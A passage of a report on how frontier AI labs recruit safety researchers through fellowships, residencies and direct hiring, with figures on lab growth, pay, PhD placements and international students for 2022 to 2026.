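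Labs may also narrow what safety researchers study. Mentors propose most fellowship projects, and they naturally propose problems that interest them and their employer. OpenAI's projects at MATS are mainly about overseeing, controlling and securing AI systems, with some conceptual work on subjects such as the concentration of power. MATS as a whole has a broader mix, with 12% of its work in early 2026 on how AI agents behave and cooperate and 10% on governance. Publication rules can narrow research further, a complaint Nicholas Carlini made about DeepMind.

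Universities also lose people. Carroll and the MATS respondent who joined Hubinger's team both left doctorates unfinished, at least for a time, and Samuel Bowman stopped recruiting students in New York while he worked at Anthropic. Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports AI safety projects, interviewed safety researchers about their careers, and three of them had dropped out of doctoral programs. A professor's departure is a larger loss than a graduate student's, because the university also loses the students that professor would have trained.

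The main argument for joining a lab is influence over the models people use. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he wrote about AI systems that seek power or only pretend to share their developers' goals. Only Anthropic can change Claude's character and test the result before release, though outsiders can criticize it.

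Carlsmith said he was speaking only for himself, but he showed his announcement to the communications staff at both organizations before publishing it. That is ordinary courtesy, but it shows how an employer can become part of the audience for a researcher's opinions. His case is also a poor guide for students because a well-known writer on AI risk can join a lab to work on a central question, while someone hired after a four-month fellowship may have little say in what the lab releases. Researchers can also lose the influence they have, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

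Kidd argues that if a lab near the frontier built a model that was almost as good as the best one and clearly safer, governments could demand the same from its competitors. Building such a model would require safety researchers at a company able to compete. Kidd still calls the current race "very reckless" and thinks governments will have to slow it down.

Access to frontier models and computing power matters more for some research topics than others. The influence-function project at Anthropic needed the company's own models and training data. According to Kidd, research on whether weaker models can supervise stronger ones also benefits from access to frontier models, because some failures may appear only when the stronger model is very capable. He does not think most interpretability research needs the latest models, since open ones are now good enough for excellent work. Hardly anyone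 at MATS runs short of computing power on a budget of $12,000.

Kidd advises many people to stay in academia and finish the doctorate, because participants with research experience do much better at MATS. A Berkeley student who works on interpretability can follow that advice and still do research that researchers at the labs will read, but a student who wants to test whether people can supervise the newest models has a better reason to leave.

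## How the hiring boom of 2022 to 2025 changed the routes

OpenAI and Anthropic each had at most a few hundred employees in 2022 and thousands by 2026. Their trial programs grew far more slowly, so most new staff must have joined some other way. Safety fellowships opened during the boom, but Google's residency had already ended by then, and the worst threat to international students' placements came after the boom.

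### How fast the labs grew

Neither company appears to publish regular staff counts. The figures below come from journalists, executives and firms that sell data about companies.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Later in 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| November 2024 | Not available | About 950 |
| 2025 | More than 3,000 (November) | 1,097 or 1,929 |
| 2026 | About 4,500 (March) | About 4,700 |

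The 2023 figures come from an undated article in The Information, apparently from the end of that year. The November 2025 figure comes from The Information's org chart of OpenAI. Fortune (2026) took the March 2026 figure from the Financial Times, which relied on two unnamed people who also described a plan to reach about 8,000 employees that year.

Anthropic's headcount is less certain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company grew from about 300 to 950 people in under a year, according to the investor research site Contrary Research. The site gives 1,097 employees for 2025, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 1,929 for 2025 and 4,747 for 2026. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* notes that market research firms often report higher headcounts than journalists do, but does not explain why.

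According to the research group Epoch AI, which relies on company statements and press reports, OpenAI's staff grew 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold. At its 1.7-fold rate, OpenAI would have 7,400 employees in 2027, so its reported plan for 2026 would put it ahead of the earlier trend.

Much of this growth is outside research. Epoch AI found from both companies' careers pages that sales and related jobs are the largest category of openings. Even so, the trial programs look small compared with the growth. OpenAI's residency takes about 30 people a year, which would have equaled 8% of its staff in early 2023 but less than 1% in 2026. When OpenAI launched the residency, former participants in its mentorship programs made up one in six of its technical staff.

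By autumn 2026, Anthropic had hired at least 53 to 71 people from its fellowship, or between 1% and 2% of the roughly 3,800 people it added after November 2024. The fellowship was much more important to the Alignment Science team, which got most of its new hires from this and similar programs for part of 2025.

### Where new doctoral graduates went

The number of new AI doctorates going into industry jumped in 2022, as it should have if the boom was emptying the universities, but then it stopped rising. The AI figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* and cover the United States and Canada. The last column, from the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, covers all computing doctorates at a fixed group of American departments.

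| Year | AI doctorates entering industry | Share of AI doctorates | Share of all computing doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 49% | Not available |
| 2015 | 77 | 63% | Not available |
| 2020 | 153 | 70% | 60.4% |
| 2022 | 280 | 77% | 63.1% |
| 2023 | 278 | 72% | 60.0% |
| 2024 | 288 | 65% | 54.8% |
| 2025 | Not available | Not available | 61.4% |

The AI shares count only graduates who went into industry, academia or government. Stanford HAI gives another 2024 figure, 62.75%, that also includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else.

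Between 2022 and 2024, the number of AI graduates entering industry rose by only eight, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. That is a fair reading, but the data on AI graduates end before Meta's large offers of 2025. Industry's share of all computing doctorates reversed most of its earlier decline in 2025, though that year's figure is uncertain because departments did not know what 28% of their graduates were doing.

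Neither series includes students who leave before graduating, for whom a lab's offer makes the biggest difference. Some indirect evidence suggests that too few left to shrink the supply of graduates. The number of computer science doctorates in the Computing Research Association's fixed group rose 16% in 2025, to a record 1,351. But most of those graduates entered their programs before the boom was well under way, so a later wave of departures might not show up yet.

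The two universities could supply only a small part of the labs' growth. In 2024 Berkeley awarded 103 doctorates in software-related AI fields and Stanford awarded 95. These counts use a broad definition that includes some applied mathematics. Stanford HAI does not break them down by employer, so the share of these graduates who went to frontier labs is unknown.

### Pay, and what Meta offered

The best-documented pay figures, such as the $219,600 annual rate for OpenAI's 2026 residents, come from employers' own advertisements. Much of the public evidence on pay for new graduates in permanent research jobs comes from professors who compete with companies for the same people.

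Sternlicht (2025), in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, reports salaries in the high six figures and sometimes above a million dollars. Larry Birnbaum, a computer scientist at Northwestern, told her that corporate researchers with doctorates could earn as much as $775,000, five times the average professor's salary of $155,000. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, described a student with no professional experience who left a doctoral program for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These accounts are secondhand, and professors are more likely to remember the offers they couldn't match.

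Even if typical offers were much lower, they would have changed the choice for a student on a stipend of about $40,000. A residency is a large raise for that student, but someone with a permanent offer at several times the residency's pay has little reason to accept a six-month trial first. High pay for permanent jobs therefore probably draws the strongest machine learning students away from trial programs, leaving more places for career changers and people without a track record.

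Meta's offers in the summer of 2025 were for leading researchers rather than new doctoral graduates. Lazarus describes reports that Mark Zuckerberg drew up a list of leading OpenAI employees and offered signing bonuses above $100 million. Other reports put Meta's packages for elite researchers at more than $300 million over four years. No public contract appears to confirm either figure.

The departures are better established. Meta hired several OpenAI employees, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff it felt as if someone had broken into their home. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Meta's tactics "crazy" and predicted they would damage the company's culture. He was trying to keep his staff from leaving, so his comments are poor evidence of what Meta paid or how Meta's culture fared.

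Sternlicht suggests that offers to established researchers may have helped raise pay for new graduates, which is plausible but hard to test. Anthropic nearly doubled its fellows' weekly stipend between 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI then set the same rate. Competition for researchers is a likely reason, though neither lab appears to have given one. Anthropic announced its program in December 2024, before Meta made its offers, so those offers can't explain why the fellowships exist.

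### Fewer general residencies, more safety fellowships

Google's AI residency ended with the 2020 intake, two years before the boom, so it is only partly right to say that residencies closed and fellowships replaced them. A second volunteer list, *all-about-ai-residency* (ankitshah009, 2018), supports this date. It includes the main program and Google health residencies in London and Palo Alto under 2020, but nothing from Google in later years. Some of its links come from dangkhoasdc's list, so the two are not fully independent.

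The list's last entries for residencies at Microsoft and Uber are also under 2020. But when ankitshah009 last updated it, in January 2023, it included 2023 programs at six organizations, including OpenAI, Meta and Apple. OpenAI's residency has continued into 2026. There is no visible sign of Anthropic's general residency after 2024, and the residency it opened in 2026 is for senior people.

The growth in safety fellowships is much clearer. OpenAI announced its Superalignment fellowships in December 2023, Anthropic followed a year later, and OpenAI added its Safety Fellowship in April 2026. During the boom, a physicist who wanted to work on alignment had more new programs to choose from than one with no particular interest in safety. The gap narrowed somewhat in 2026, when Anthropic opened fellowships in other subjects.

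Google's job cuts came too late to explain this shift. Its parent company, Alphabet, announced in January 2023 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, and Google merged Brain with DeepMind that April. Both came about three years after the last residency intake. They could have reduced the number of hosts for student researchers, but Google has not published the intake figures needed to check.

The growth of safety teams is a better explanation. A fellowship needs mentors, and a lab with only a few safety researchers could not have supervised more than 200 fellows. However, the labs do not appear to publish yearly figures for the size of their safety teams, so it is hard to tell whether the fellowships followed the teams' growth or caused it. The explanation also fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI opened its second safety fellowship after dissolving the team behind the first.

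Anthropic may also have started its fellowship to keep testing less experienced researchers while it was being careful about permanent jobs. In November 2024 Amodei said that Anthropic had deliberately slowed its hiring and had focused on senior people from top companies and theoretical physicists who learned fast. The next month it announced the fellowship, a program for outsiders who would not be employees. Anthropic's stated aim was to speed up safety research, and it could have had both aims.

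The cost of computing probably also shaped the new programs. In 2016 a Google resident could run experiments on hundreds of chips. Training a leading language model now takes far more computing power than any lab would give a newcomer, but a fellow can study how a finished model behaves with about $15,000 of computing a month, slightly less than the fellow's stipend. That budget is enough to study many safety questions but too small for many questions about training large models, which would favor safety projects even if a lab had no other reason to choose them.

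### Micah Carroll and direct hiring

Micah Carroll appears to have been hired directly from his Berkeley doctorate onto OpenAI's safety team, though the public evidence doesn't settle it. On an older version of his homepage, Carroll describes himself as a fifth-year student advised by Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell. He lists no internships at all, so the page can't rule one out. He is on leave from Berkeley, according to his MATS biography, which doesn't cover how OpenAI hired him.

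Before his doctorate, Carroll was a research intern at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to Wonderfest's *Micah Carroll*. In 2019, the year he finished his bachelor's degree, he was first author of a paper on how AI systems can coordinate with people. His co-authors included Dragan, Rohin Shah and Pieter Abbeel. He then stayed at the center for his doctorate. The internship seems to have served as a trial for graduate school, much as a lab's internship can serve as a trial for a job.

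By his fifth year, Carroll's homepage listed 13 papers, including work on recommender systems that shift their users' preferences, AI systems that manipulate people, and the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI could judge his interest in safety and his choice of problems from this public record, and could also have asked his advisors. One advisor, Dragan, runs safety research at Google DeepMind, yet Carroll went to a competitor, so a student's prospects do not depend only on where the advisor also works.

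The MATS page also has short biographies of Carroll's colleagues. None of the 18 OpenAI mentors mentions having been an intern, resident or fellow at the company. Four mention a completed doctorate, from Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Princeton and Sussex. Two had worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them had also worked at Anthropic. For people like these, a job at another safety organization may have given OpenAI the kind of evidence that a placement would. The biographies may omit some placements, but they are consistent with a team that hires mostly people with a track record elsewhere.

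It is less clear that the boom made direct hiring more common. OpenAI had already hired Daniel Ziegler and Google had already hired Nicholas Carlini in 2018, and neither had a documented placement. The number of jobs did grow. Revelio Labs estimates that Anthropic's new job postings rose from 30 a month in 2023 to 422 a month in 2026. Epoch AI warns that one posting can lead to ten hires or none, but an increase this large must have given students more chances to apply without a program.

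Berkeley also helps its graduates find permanent jobs directly. In June 2026, its AI research lab, BAIR, published a showcase of graduating doctoral students with their contact details, research interests and the jobs they wanted (BAIR, 2026). Recruiters can use it to approach students such as Junhao Xiong, who builds generative models of proteins and was looking for a research scientist job. The showcase doesn't list the jobs they got.

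Student placements continued alongside direct hiring. According to his *CV*, Druv Pai began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2023 and was a student researcher at Google Research in the summer of 2025 and at Google DeepMind that fall. He had spent the previous summer and fall as an intern at NexusFlow, a smaller AI company. His record shows that Google was still taking Berkeley students late in the boom and that a placement could continue into the fall. One student's record can't show whether such placements were becoming more or less common.

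### Papers a student can use

Labs have become more secretive as their models have become more valuable, which could make a placement less useful for a thesis. Carlini's complaint about getting papers approved at Google DeepMind is some evidence of this. Anasse Bari, a computer science professor at New York University, told Sternlicht that competition for talent was pushing research toward "proprietary innovation."

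These accounts suggest a change at Google, but neither is about students. The best evidence would be the share of student researchers whose projects led to papers each year, but Google does not appear to publish it. Longer placements are riskier. A student who spends a summer and a fall at Google, as Pai did, could lose more than half a year of thesis work if the company refused permission to publish.

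The safety fellowships moved in the opposite direction, since their fellows are expected to produce public work. A Berkeley doctoral student who cares about the thesis may now be better off as an outside fellow than as an intern with full access to a lab's systems.

### International students

International students took part in the hiring boom despite work authorization rules. They earned 55% of American doctorates in software-related AI fields in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The Computing Research Association found that about 93% of the 2025 computing graduates whose location it knew took first jobs in the United States. Since nonresidents earned at least half of the doctorates in computer science, many of those jobs must have gone to people who needed work authorization.

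Stanford limits full-time internships to the summer, which conflicts with the dates of several new fellowships. After graduation, international students can usually work under Optional Practical Training without fitting the job around a term. These rules give them a reason to skip internships and fellowships during the doctorate and apply for a permanent job when they finish, while American students have more freedom to try a lab first.

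In 2026, Anthropic also left more of the work of arranging authorization to its fellowship applicants. The federal guidance of August 2026, the most serious threat to internships, came after the boom period, and a judge later stayed it.

There are early signs that the supply of students is shrinking. International applications to doctoral programs in computing rose 88% between 2022 and 2025, but the number of new computer science doctoral students fell 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of a steep fall in master's enrollment, but it is less clear how much they contributed to the doctoral decline. Because a doctorate takes five or six years, any effect on the number of graduates will mostly appear around 2030.

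### How the universities responded

Professors elsewhere have complained more publicly than those at Berkeley and Stanford. Sternlicht interviewed department chairs and professors at Chicago, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Northwestern, who disagreed about whether there was a brain drain. Birnbaum described competing with Google for a promising researcher who was due to meet its co-founder Sergey Brin and its chief executive during a visit. Hoffman saw no reason to make students stay if they could already get the job they wanted.

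Stanford's public response has been calmer. In slides from 2022, Huang said that work in industry can benefit the student, the advisor and the company. Stanford HAI went further in 2026 and disputed that there was a brain drain, though its figures cover where graduates go and can't show whether professors are leaving. Neither university's computer science department appears to have announced a new leave rule in response to the boom, but Carroll's case shows that Berkeley could grant leave to a student with a lab job.

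The boom's effect on joint appointments is less clear. Sternlicht writes that before ChatGPT, labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind often let established academics keep a part-time university post so they could continue to train doctoral students. Bari thinks such arrangements have declined because companies now offer millions of dollars to work full-time, but other professors told Sternlicht they had seen no change. Dragan's two posts show that the arrangement survives at Berkeley. But neither Berkeley nor Stanford appears to publish how many of its AI faculty also work for a lab, so outsiders can't tell how common such arrangements still are.
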